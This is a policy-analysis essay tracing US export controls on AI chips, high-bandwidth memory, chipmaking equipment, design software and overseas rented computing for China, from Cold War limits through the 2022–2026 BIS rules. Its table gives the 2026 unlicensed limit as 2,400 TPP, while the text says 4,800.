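CSIS puts the country-wide limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack's area. HBM2, which manufacturers introduced in 2016, falls below the limit, and every later generation is above it. HBM3e, the best memory of 2024, moved roughly four times as much data per stack as HBM2. Sellers of HBM2 must still deal directly with the final user, who may not use it for AI or build it into AI chips.

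This limit applies to memory sold separately. Whether a finished processor is restricted depends on its own TPP and density, so a Chinese company could still get newer HBM by buying an H20 that contains it. That would help the company run AI programs, but it wouldn't help Huawei make its own chips, which the rule was mainly meant to hinder.

### Which way the limits have moved

In the nine years to January 2002, Presidents raised the computer limit seven times. In the first three years of the country-wide chip controls, BIS kept the TPP limit at 4,800, closed the gap that Nvidia had used and extended the rules to memory. The unchanged limit also became stricter as chips improved. It was 30% of the TPP of Nvidia's best chip in late 2022, but only about 8% by January 2026, since the company's B300 had a TPP of around 60,000.

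The H200 decision of January 2026 kept the TPP limit of 4,800, above which a company must apply for a license. BIS now considers applications on their merits up to a TPP of just under 21,000, a higher limit than before, and a company should expect a refusal above it. This second limit works much like the old CoCom limits, which also marked the most that officials would normally approve. The separate limit on memory bandwidth is 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the H200 moves 4,800.

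This could be a very large change for Chinese buyers. The 21,000 limit is nearly nine times the TPP of the H20, the best chip Nvidia had designed for sale in China under the 2023 limits. No single increase in the MTOPS limits was as big, although those increases removed the need for a licence and this one does not. If BIS approves most applications, the tightening since 2022 will have been partly reversed. If it approves few or attaches conditions that buyers won't accept, the 2023 limits will remain the effective ones. Either way, Chinese buyers still can't buy Nvidia's newest chips, such as the B300, which has nearly four times the TPP of the H200.

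### How far below the best product

To compare a limit of 4,800 TPP with one of 190,000 MTOPS, each has to be measured against what was on sale at the time. The shares below are estimates, and the one for 1987 is especially rough.

| Date | Limit for a civilian buyer in China | Best product at the time | Limit as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1971 | No American computers | Any computer | Zero |
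| 1987 | 155 million bits per second | Supercomputers in the low hundreds of MTOPS | A few per cent |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | NEC's record machine, 41 trillion operations per second | Under 0.5% |
| 2003 | No general limit on microprocessors | Any microprocessor | 100% |
| October 2022 | H800 | H100 | 100% of computing speed, with a slower link |
| November 2023 | H20 | H100 | 15% |
| January 2026 | TPP of 2,400, or 21,000 for the easier review | B300 | 4%, or 35% |

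The 1987 figure relies on Tech Monitor's estimate that 550 million bits per second was equivalent to about 17 million instructions per second, which makes 155 million bits per second about 5 million instructions per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the supercomputers of the period in the low hundreds of MTOPS.

The 2002 limit looks like the strictest since the embargo in the table because it is compared with NEC's machine, a single installation with thousands of processors. Hardly anyone could buy its equal. Compared with ordinary servers, the limit was so high that only one company in ten made anything near it. The fairest comparison with today's rules is probably between single processors. On that basis, the controls went from no general limit in 2003 to 15% of the best chip in late 2023, much stricter than at any time in the previous two decades. Whether this is stricter than CoCom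 in the 1980s is harder to say. The 2026 limit for unlicensed sales is about as far below the best product as the 1987 limit was, but in 1987 sellers also needed permission for computers below the limit.

Limits on chips are also hard to compare with limits on whole computers, because the 2023 rule did not restrict how many H20s a Chinese company could buy. About seven H20s have the combined TPP of one H100, and 10,000 have the combined TPP of roughly 1,500 H100s, although linking more chips costs more money, uses more electricity and loses some of the speed.

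TPP also measures only arithmetic. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory is somewhat faster, transferring about 4.0 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35. The H20 is far behind the H100 for training large models, which depends heavily on arithmetic. But when a trained model generates an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so the H20 can come close to the H100 and sometimes beat it.

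## Limits on chipmaking equipment and know-how

A country that cannot buy the best chips can try to make them, but it needs the machines and people who know how to run them. Although the United States has controlled chipmaking machines since the transistor era, officials in the late 1990s approved most of the sales to China that they reviewed. Since October 2022, they have applied a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips.

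### The Bucy Report's case for guarding know-how

CoCom's lists covered almost every stage of chipmaking. An early list included equipment for making any silicon transistor and machines for slicing and testing silicon wafers, the thin discs on which factories build chips. It also included masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of a chip, and the machines for making them.

A Pentagon advisory panel argued in 1976 that export controls should not start from lists of goods. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, is usually called the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the chip subcommittee.

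All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, meaning "the detail of how to do things", mattered far more than anything else. Engineers learn this detail slowly but can teach it quickly. Those who took a finished product apart could rarely work out how to make it. Once released, know-how could not be taken back, and the buyer could build on it for years.

The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring know-how. Ready-to-run factories ranked highest in all four industries, with joint ventures and licences with extensive teaching close behind. Machines that came with know-how ranked above the same machines without it. Sales of finished products ranked near the bottom, just above brochures and trade exhibits.

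Some machines deserved special care even when sold without instruction in how to use them. The panel called a machine "keystone" equipment if it completed a production line. Suppose a Soviet factory needed ten machines to make a chip and could buy nine of them anywhere. The factory could not make the chip without the tenth, so an embargo on that one machine would have most of the effect of an embargo on all ten.

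How long a lead could last depended on how the United States had gained it. If both countries were improving the same technology step by step, the gap would narrow regardless of export controls. Officials should then compare what the buyer would gain immediately from a sale with what it would soon learn on its own. But if the United States had made a leap that the buyer had not, officials should refuse to export any key element of it.

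The panel said that a buyer's statement of civilian use could not stop a factory from using a capable machine to make military chips. It also warned that communist countries might hire US citizens as consultants to set up production. The law already covered such help if the technology was American, but the consultants might not know this and the government might not find out.

The panel wanted to free most products and drastically shorten the CoCom list in return for tight control of know-how. Washington was readier to tighten controls on know-how than to loosen those on products. The Export Administration Act of 1979 required the Defense Department to compile a list of militarily critical technologies, and the Reagan administration proposed to expand it. The Congressional Research Service (1982) named complete microelectronics processes and equipment among the technologies at issue. Yet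 the Defense Department was still defending controls on ordinary personal computers in the 1980s.

### What the auditors found in 2002

The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* lists chipmaking equipment among the goods on which Washington relaxed controls in the 1990s. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then studied what China had done with its access. Its staff spoke to more than 170 people in government, industry and universities, visited chip factories and a research institute in China, and analysed the Commerce Department's licensing records. Christoff published the results in April 2002.

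The study compared the smallest features that factories in each country could make commercially. It defined a generation as a cut of about 28% in feature size, and the last column below uses that definition. A micron is 1,000 nanometres.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Generations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
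| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1 |

The auditors reported that the gap had narrowed from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less. Measured in generations, as the auditors defined them, it widened until the mid-1990s and then closed very fast. The rapid narrowing coincided with a wave of foreign investment. Of China's eight newest major chip factories, five had begun as joint ventures and three relied wholly on foreign money. The Bucy Report had ranked joint ventures among the most effective channels for transferring technology.

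The Defense Department disputed the final Chinese figure, citing a November 2001 press release in which SMIC, then a new company, put itself at 0.25 micron. The auditors replied that they had met SMIC's managers and checked the figure with the company afterwards. At 0.25 micron, China would have been two generations behind instead of one. In any case, most Chinese demand was for much older chips, with features of 0.6 micron or more.

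Chinese factories had bought much of their equipment legally. The American control list was broad, covering machines for deposition, etching, lithography and testing, along with masks and purified gases. But from fiscal year 1997 to 2000, officials approved 64.6% of licence applications for chipmaking equipment and 78.3% of those for materials. They refused about 0.5% of the nearly $1.6 billion in proposed sales. They could also return an application without deciding it, which may account for much of the gap between the approval and refusal rates.

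A company could lose a sale because of licensing delays, even when officials had no firm objection to it. In 2001 SMIC cancelled an order for a mask-making machine from ETEC, a Californian company, because the licence was taking too long, and bought a Swedish one instead. The Commerce Department later let ETEC sell SMIC a more advanced model.

Licences usually came with conditions, such as a minimum feature size for the chips or a list of customers the factory could not supply. In the previous five years, American officials in China had made no visits to check such conditions on chipmaking equipment. The system therefore depended on the kind of promise that the Bucy Report had told the government not to trust.

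### Two generations behind

In March 2001, the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration and the head of technology security at a Defense Department agency told the auditors that the government was using these licences to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial factories. They said that nobody had written the practice down. The published regulations said only that officials would generally approve sales to China unless an item would contribute directly and significantly to certain military capabilities, such as air superiority and antisubmarine warfare.

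When the auditors circulated a draft, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that this was US policy. They said they judged each application on its facts under the published regulations. The State Department added that the approvals, such as those for equipment in Motorola's factory in Tianjin, disproved the claim.

The auditors replied that they were describing practice, which could differ from written policy. They noted that Motorola's equipment worked at 0.25 micron, two generations behind the best factories, which was consistent with that practice. The under secretary had confirmed the account in January 2002, after leaving office. The Commerce Department also undercut its own denial by saying in its detailed comments that certain exports were "limited to two generations behind state-of-the-art levels". The exceptions it mentioned were for factories wholly owned by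 American companies.

This is good evidence that the practice existed, but it seems to have been a rule of thumb for some sales rather than a firm limit. The auditors found that American, European and Japanese companies had all sold China equipment advanced enough to exceed it. In January 2002, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association testified that it was an objective the government was failing to meet. The auditors did not endorse the practice. They wanted the government to study what China could buy elsewhere, choose a limit it could justify, and write that limit down.

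The State Department reasonably replied that China would probably have obtained better machines sooner without any controls, but the auditors declined to speculate. They had also found that no other member of the Wassenaar Arrangement shared the US concern about these sales, which limited what American refusals could achieve.

The idea persisted after the dispute ended. In a conference speech, *Emily Kilcrease, senior fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC*, Kilcrease describes an earlier policy of allowing most civilian trade with China as long as the United States was confident of staying one to two generations ahead. The law behind this policy also changed little before 2022. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that equipment on the control list needed a licence for every Chinese buyer, private or public, and that officials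 decided case by case.

### Trusted factories, from 2007

In June 2007 the Commerce Department created the Validated End-User programme, which let American suppliers ship approved items to some Chinese factories without a licence. A company applied once, naming the items it wanted and the sites that would receive them. A committee from several departments examined its ownership, customers and record, and had to agree unanimously to admit it. The factory had to keep records, use the equipment only for civilian purposes and accept visits from American officials.

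The department expected the programme to help trade and to free its staff to examine less familiar buyers. It admitted the first five companies that October, and three of them could receive chipmaking equipment or materials. SMIC was one of the three, and BIS put it on the Entity List thirteen years later.

When the auditors returned in 2008, Christoff reported that hardly anyone was using the programme. About 6% of American chipmaking equipment exports to China had gone through it, and only one of the three companies had received any shipments under it. Some suppliers preferred the licences they already had.

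Inspection was the more serious problem. The department had called visits critical to the programme but had started it without an agreement with Beijing on how to conduct them. In October 2007 China's commerce ministry forbade Chinese companies to host foreign export control officials without its permission. The department then fell back on a 2004 agreement for checking licensed goods, which required a statement from the Chinese government for shipments. The new programme was meant to avoid that paperwork. American officials also had no settled procedure for visits.

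The auditors recommended suspending the programme until the department fixed both problems. The department refused, saying that the 2004 agreement covered all inspections and that its general procedures for checking exports were sufficient. The auditors disagreed because those procedures were for confirming the use of one licensed item, while a visit under the programme had to examine a whole company.

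In July 2008 China was still about one generation behind the United States in chipmaking, at 65 nanometres against 45. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had licensed IBM's 45-nanometre manufacturing technology in December 2007, for chips in products such as mobile phones. Chinese companies made only about 3% of the equipment that the country's chip factories bought in 2006, and none of the lithography equipment. Lithography was therefore the closest to a keystone in the Bucy Report's sense.

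The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix later ran their Chinese memory factories under the programme. BIS withdrew their status at the end of 2025. It said it would license what they needed to run their existing factories, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology.

### The production limits of October 2022

The October 2022 rule tied controls on equipment to what a factory makes. A Chinese factory counts as advanced if it produces any of these:

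- **Logic chips** at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with transistors that rise from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat on it. Leading factories adopted such transistors at about that level.
- **DRAM**, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nm or below. The figure is the half-pitch, or half the distance between one line and the next in the repeating pattern of memory cells.
- **NAND**, which keeps data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers. Makers of NAND add capacity mainly by stacking cells upwards, so a count of layers tells more than a width does.

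An American supplier therefore has to find out what its customer produces. If the factory is advanced, the supplier needs a licence for any item under the Export Administration Regulations, even an ordinary pump or valve that could go to most of the world without one. If the supplier cannot tell, it still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. The rule also covers parts for Chinese companies that make chipmaking machines, to prevent China from building its own tools with American components. Officials presume denial for Chinese-owned factories but review each case for factories owned by companies from the United States or close allies.

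Two of the three limits were at levels Chinese companies had already reached. SMIC had begun producing 14 nm chips in 2019, and the memory maker YMTC had announced a 128-layer chip in 2020. BIS was therefore trying to stop existing production from growing, and perhaps to make it hard to sustain, which went further than anything in GAO's account of the old practice.

Such a rule is limited by what the seller knows. A factory that makes 28 nm chips today may move to 14 nm after the machines arrive. The Bucy Report had favored judging a machine by what it could do, whatever the buyer said. BIS moved closer to that approach over the next two years by listing many more machines.

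### Help from Americans

The 2022 rule also restricts what "US persons" may do. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under American law. They need a licence to ship, deliver or service items for an advanced Chinese factory, even if the items are foreign-made and contain no American technology.

This went well beyond the law that the Bucy Report had described, which applied to American consultants only if they passed on American technology. An American engineer in Shanghai could now break US law by servicing a Dutch machine, even if the work involved no American technology. Within days, ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

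BIS narrowed this restriction in October 2023 by exempting Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless Chinese owners control the company. By then the Dutch and Japanese governments had introduced their own equipment controls. The restriction still applies to Americans who work for Chinese chip companies, and it denies those companies the hands-on teaching that the Bucy Report described as highly effective.

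### More machines and software, 2023 and 2024

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added only a narrow group of deposition machines to the control list. A year later it replaced that entry with a much longer set covering machines for lithography, etching, deposition and growing thin crystal layers. A machine on the list needs a licence for China regardless of what the factory using it makes. BIS (2023) defended the controls as "calibrated", saying they interfered with commercial trade no more than security required.

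The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the lithography entry with workarounds in mind. Chipmakers can print a layer in several passes on an older deep ultraviolet machine, but only if each pass lines up with the last. BIS therefore used alignment error, known as overlay, as one of its tests, and covered machines with an error of up to 2.4 nanometres. It also removed the de minimis allowance for some foreign lithography machines. The details were hard to get right, and in April 2024 BIS issued corrections and clarifications to this and related rules that filled 30 pages of the Federal Register.

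In September 2024, BIS restricted know-how directly by placing worldwide controls on the technology for developing and producing chips with "gate-all-around" transistors. In these transistors, the newest type, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. The rule made an exception for countries that had adopted matching controls.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The equipment included tools for etching, deposition, lithography, inspection and cleaning. Some of the software can be used to get around hardware limits, because it raises the output of advanced machines or lets less advanced ones make advanced chips. BIS also replaced the 18 nm test for DRAM with tests of how tightly a chip packs its memory cells.

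The January 2026 easing applied to finished chips such as the H200 and left these equipment rules in place. Treating the two differently makes some sense, since a Chinese company that buys an H200 learns little about how to make one. But the Bucy Report would not clearly support the sale, because it made an exception for products whose performance itself had direct military value, and American officials had justified the chip controls on that ground.

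### The software for designing chips

Chips can have billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers use design software that arranges the circuits, tests them and prepares the patterns for the factory. Three companies dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but has its roots in the United States.

Until 2025 the controls on this software were narrow. An August 2022 rule required a licence for programs used to design chips with gate-all-around transistors. Companies on the Entity List needed a licence for ordinary programs too, but most Chinese chip designers could buy those without one.

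In May 2025, BIS sent letters requiring a licence to supply even ordinary chip design software to any customer in China. For the roughly six weeks it lasted, this was one of the broadest controls on Chinese chipmaking, because it covered designers of simple chips as well as advanced ones. The narrower controls remain, so a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List can again license most design software but needs permission for programs used to design chips with the newest transistors.

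### What each aim would let a factory buy

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new aim for export controls. His speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), described the earlier approach as a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, although three departments had told auditors that this was not policy. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, Sullivan said, the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

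Rasser (2023), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, called this new baseline the most important part of the speech. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column on the speech, gave more weight to a passage in which Sullivan presented the controls on Russia as a way to degrade an enemy's battlefield capabilities. Weakening the other side would be a more hostile aim than staying ahead of it.

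The two-generation practice and the logic limit that BIS adopted, compared in the table below, have very different consequences for a factory. The figures from 2022 on are trade names, so the count of generations is approximate.

| Date | Limit | Best commercial production | Best production the limit allows in China | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Two-generation practice | 0.13 micron | 0.25 micron | 2 |
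| Late 2022 | Two-generation practice, if it had continued | 3 nm | 7 nm | 2 |
| Late 2022 | October 2022 rule | 3 nm | 20 nm | 5 |
| 2026 | Two-generation practice, if it had continued | 2 nm | 5 nm | 2 |
| 2026 | October 2022 rule | 2 nm | 20 nm | 6 |

Under the old practice, a Chinese factory could expect better American machines every few years, as leading chipmakers moved to newer generations. The 10 nm limit that BIS set for SMIC in 2020 still roughly fitted this pattern, since 10 nm was about two generations behind the 5 nm chips then entering production in Taiwan. The 2022 limit is fixed, so the permitted gap grows with each new generation. That permitted gap is now wider than the five generations that separated the United States and China in 1986. The actual gap is smaller, because Chinese factories have kept working with machines they bought earlier or obtained elsewhere.

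Taken literally, Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead would mean refusing anything that helped a Chinese factory improve, including tools for making the older chips whose sales pay for research into newer ones. BIS's rules are less strict. A Shanghai factory that makes 28 nm chips for cars and is not on the Entity List can still order an American etching machine without a licence if the model is not on the control list. If the factory starts a 14 nm line in the same building, its supplier will need a licence even for a replacement valve, and should expect a refusal.

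## Control over foreign-made goods and computing rented abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. A control on goods leaving American ports would miss most of this trade. The United States therefore claims authority over some goods that foreigners make and sell to one another. Since 19 November 2026 it has also claimed authority over some computing that foreigners rent out.

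### Three legal routes

Re-export licensing is the simplest way the United States controls American goods abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to an American item wherever it goes, so a German factory that wants to resell a controlled American etching machine to Shanghai needs the same licence as a seller in California.

The de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain American parts or software. The seller adds up the value of the American content that would need a licence if it went to the destination on its own, then divides that total by the price of the whole product. For China, the EAR usually apply if the share is above 25%. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, the limit is 10%.

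The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, applies to foreign-made goods based on how they were made. The original version covered goods made directly from controlled American technical data. Later versions also cover a factory's output if the factory, or an important machine in it, is a product of American technology.

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, using American etching and deposition machines, and wants to ship it to Shanghai.

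1. **Re-export.** The chip did not come from the United States, so TSMC needs no re-export licence for it as an American item.
2. **De minimis.** The finished processor sells for $10,000 and contains one controlled American component worth $1,000. The American share is 10%, well under the limit. The etching machines may have cost far more than the chips on any one order, but they don't count because they are not part of the product.
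3. **Foreign direct product.** The machines come from American technology, the chip is above the TPP limit of 4,800, and the buyer is in China. TSMC needs a licence from Washington, although the designer, the manufacturer and the buyer are all foreign.

The last test covers practically every advanced chip in the world, because every leading factory depends on American machines. Until 2020, the rule generally applied only if both the American technology and the foreign product were under national-security controls, and most commercial chips were not.

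### The Soviet gas pipeline

The best-known Cold War dispute over foreign-made goods concerned a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres that the Soviet Union was building to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. West German, French and Italian companies had agreed to buy the gas, and European banks were financing the equipment. When the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan held Moscow responsible and stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

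The pipeline needed turbines to drive its gas compressors. John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy were building the turbines to a design by the American company General Electric, which also supplied the rotors. General Electric could no longer send the rotors, but Alsthom-Atlantique in France had a licence to make them.

On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to equipment from American companies' foreign subsidiaries, whatever it contained, and to equipment that independent foreign companies made with American technology under licence. The ban also applied to contracts that the companies had already signed. Washington argued that a subsidiary under American control counted as American, and that US technology stayed under US law after its sale. It also pointed out that many foreign licensees had promised in their contracts to follow American export rules.

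The European Community protested that the measures broke international law. European leaders also pointed out that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union grain. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade to order John Brown and several other companies not to comply. The French government ordered Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and the first of them left Le Havre by ship in August. The Commerce Department responded by cutting off Dresser-France and other suppliers from American goods, though it soon narrowed the penalty to oil and gas equipment. In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to honour its Soviet contract, ruling that the United States had no right under international law to forbid the sale.

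Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He cited an understanding with the allies on future trade with the Soviet Union, but the French government denied having joined it. The pipeline opened, and in 1985 Congress limited the President's power to use foreign policy controls to break existing contracts.

### Chips for Huawei, then for all of China

In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. Foreign factories that used certain American software, technology or equipment needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs, even ordinary chips. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to any deal in which Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. The extended rule covered phone processors from Taiwan's MediaTek and memory from Samsung.

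TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after the May rule and stopped deliveries in September, although Huawei had provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue in 2019. No allied government ordered its companies to ignore the rule, whereas Britain and France had ordered theirs to ignore US controls in 1982. The most likely reason is that the manufacturers had more to lose. A turbine maker could finish an order with rotors from France, but a chip factory constantly needs American machines, spare parts and technicians.

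The October 2022 rule applied the same method to all of China. In 2021 the Shanghai company in the example could have ordered its chip from TSMC freely if it had no connection with Huawei and was not building weapons, but a year later TSMC needed a licence. The new rule covered many more buyers than the Huawei rule but far fewer goods, since it applied only to the most capable chips and to items for supercomputers. A separate version covered 28 named Chinese organisations.

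BIS later used this rule to enforce its limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make most of the world's HBM, so a limit only on memory shipped from the United States would have had little effect.

### Foreign chipmaking machines

Chipmaking machines posed a different legal problem, because a Dutch or Japanese company may design and build them with little American content. In 2023 ASML was still selling China older deep ultraviolet machines that the Dutch government did not restrict. The United States could not stop these sales under the 25% rule.

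In October 2023 BIS cut the allowance to zero for this class of lithography machine when it was going to an advanced Chinese factory, so one controlled American part was enough to require a US licence. BIS exempted machines from countries that controlled the same equipment themselves. This let the Dutch government take back the decision in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for the models in question.

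The December 2024 rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), went much further by creating two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covers listed types of chipmaking equipment going to any buyer in China, and the other covers a wider range of equipment going to companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, note that BIS added 140 names to the list on the same day, though only some received the mark.

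Under both versions, a machine can come under American control because of a chip inside it. For example, a South Korean cleaning machine might have no American parts but contain a small Taiwanese chip, made on American equipment, that controls the pumps. If the machine is on the list, its maker needs an American licence to sell it to China because of that chip. Since every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, and nearly every chip factory uses American equipment, the controls cover nearly all machines of the listed types.

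This is probably the widest formal claim over foreign goods in any of the chip rules, but BIS exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, the two most important foreign suppliers. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt.

### Chips made to order

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know who the chips are for. This had become a practical problem by late 2024, after investigators found silicon from TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors.

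BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. Many phone and car chips also fall in this range, so the foundry needs a way to show that a chip isn't restricted.

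BIS (2026) lists three ways to do so. The chip's designer may be on BIS's list of approved companies. The designer may instead be "authorized", a provisional status for companies from Taiwan and friendly countries that give the foundry certain information. Or an approved packaging company, which encases the finished chip and connects it to its memory, may vouch for the chip.

Packagers do this mainly by counting transistors. A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors normally passes. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion and the H100 has 80 billion, so the limit is well below the chips that most concern BIS. A packager can check the count fairly easily, whereas a designer could understate a chip's speed. The provisional status was due to become harder to obtain on 13 April 2026, but BIS postponed the change four days before that date.

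Under the foundry rule, the Shanghai company could no longer falsely tell TSMC that its AI chip was for a games console and expect TSMC to accept the claim without evidence.

The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. According to Morrison Foerster, the routes now open to them depend on the location of the designer and of its ultimate parent's headquarters. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the purpose is to oversee companies that use advanced chip production in third countries. A Chinese company might, for instance, set up a design office in Singapore and order from Taiwan under a new name. The change also affects genuine Singaporean designers, who now have fewer ways to show that their chips are harmless.

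### The AI Diffusion Rule

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. The October 2023 rules already required licences for advanced chips going to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The new rule extended this requirement to every country but exempted some buyers.

The AI Diffusion Rule put countries in three groups. Companies in 18 close US partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. The US still presumed it would deny licenses for exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country, including Poland, India and Switzerland, received an allocation of about 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

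Buyers in the middle group had several ways to get chips:

- **Small orders.** An exporter could ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one buyer under a licence exception, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.
- **Ordinary licences.** These counted against the host country's allocation.
- **National status.** A trusted company could get its own allocation for data centres in a particular country. In its guidance, BIS said that these chips would not count against the country's total.
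- **Universal status.** Companies from the United States and certain partner countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, except in arms-embargoed countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced the first control on model weights, the numbers a trained AI model uses to work out its answers. The control covered certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without training it, so a control on chips alone would not protect the model from theft.

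Companies were to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Industry and several allies objected, and two days before the deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. Some provisions restated older requirements, such as the licence needed for sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that this requirement was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

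The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. But as Morrison Foerster points out, it kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which still applies to shipments anywhere in the world. BIS therefore has authority over an AI chip that TSMC ships from Taiwan to Germany, although it does not require a licence for an ordinary German buyer. Without that authority, BIS would find it hard to control what a German data centre did with the chip.

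### Rented computing

A company can train an AI model as well on a chip it rents over the internet as on one it owns. For years BIS did not regulate such rentals. In January 2009 it issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The customer received results, but no goods, software or technology changed hands.

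Chinese companies rented many chips abroad, which was generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. The most prominent example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and others. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

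BIS had begun to ask about remote users before November. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips requires applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, and requires the buyer to screen its customers. Those conditions apply only to chips sold under the new policy.

#### How the November rule works

The rule regulates the chips and not the rental itself, so it leaves the 2009 opinion partly intact. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

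The restriction still applies to the chips after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys them for local customers and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. The de minimis rule does not exempt the chips, even when they are built into a foreign-made server. BIS reviews applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial it applies to many direct sales.

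"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A Chinese customer can therefore use about 760 H100s in one data centre before the rule applies. With Nvidia's newer B300, the number falls to about 200. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72, so three full racks would exceed the limit.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, each with the same TPP as an H100. Together they had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. Training took about two months, so the same work would have taken about five months on the 758 chips that fit under the limit. A company could therefore still train a model like V3 below the limit, but it would struggle to train a leading model of 2026, which needs far more computing power.

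BIS tried to stop data centres from dividing a large order between sites to get round the limit. It adds up the computing power of data centres whose networks let them share work and data as a single system. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. That would help it run finished models for many users, but would help less with training one large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

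Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until about 17 February 2027, 90 days, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, which could matter a great deal to companies that relied on the old opinions.

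#### Five more countries

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there may end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

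A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence to get H200s for its own customers, while an American cloud company operating in Malaysia does not. The data centre rule also applies to either company if it gives a Chinese customer access to more than 12 million TPP.

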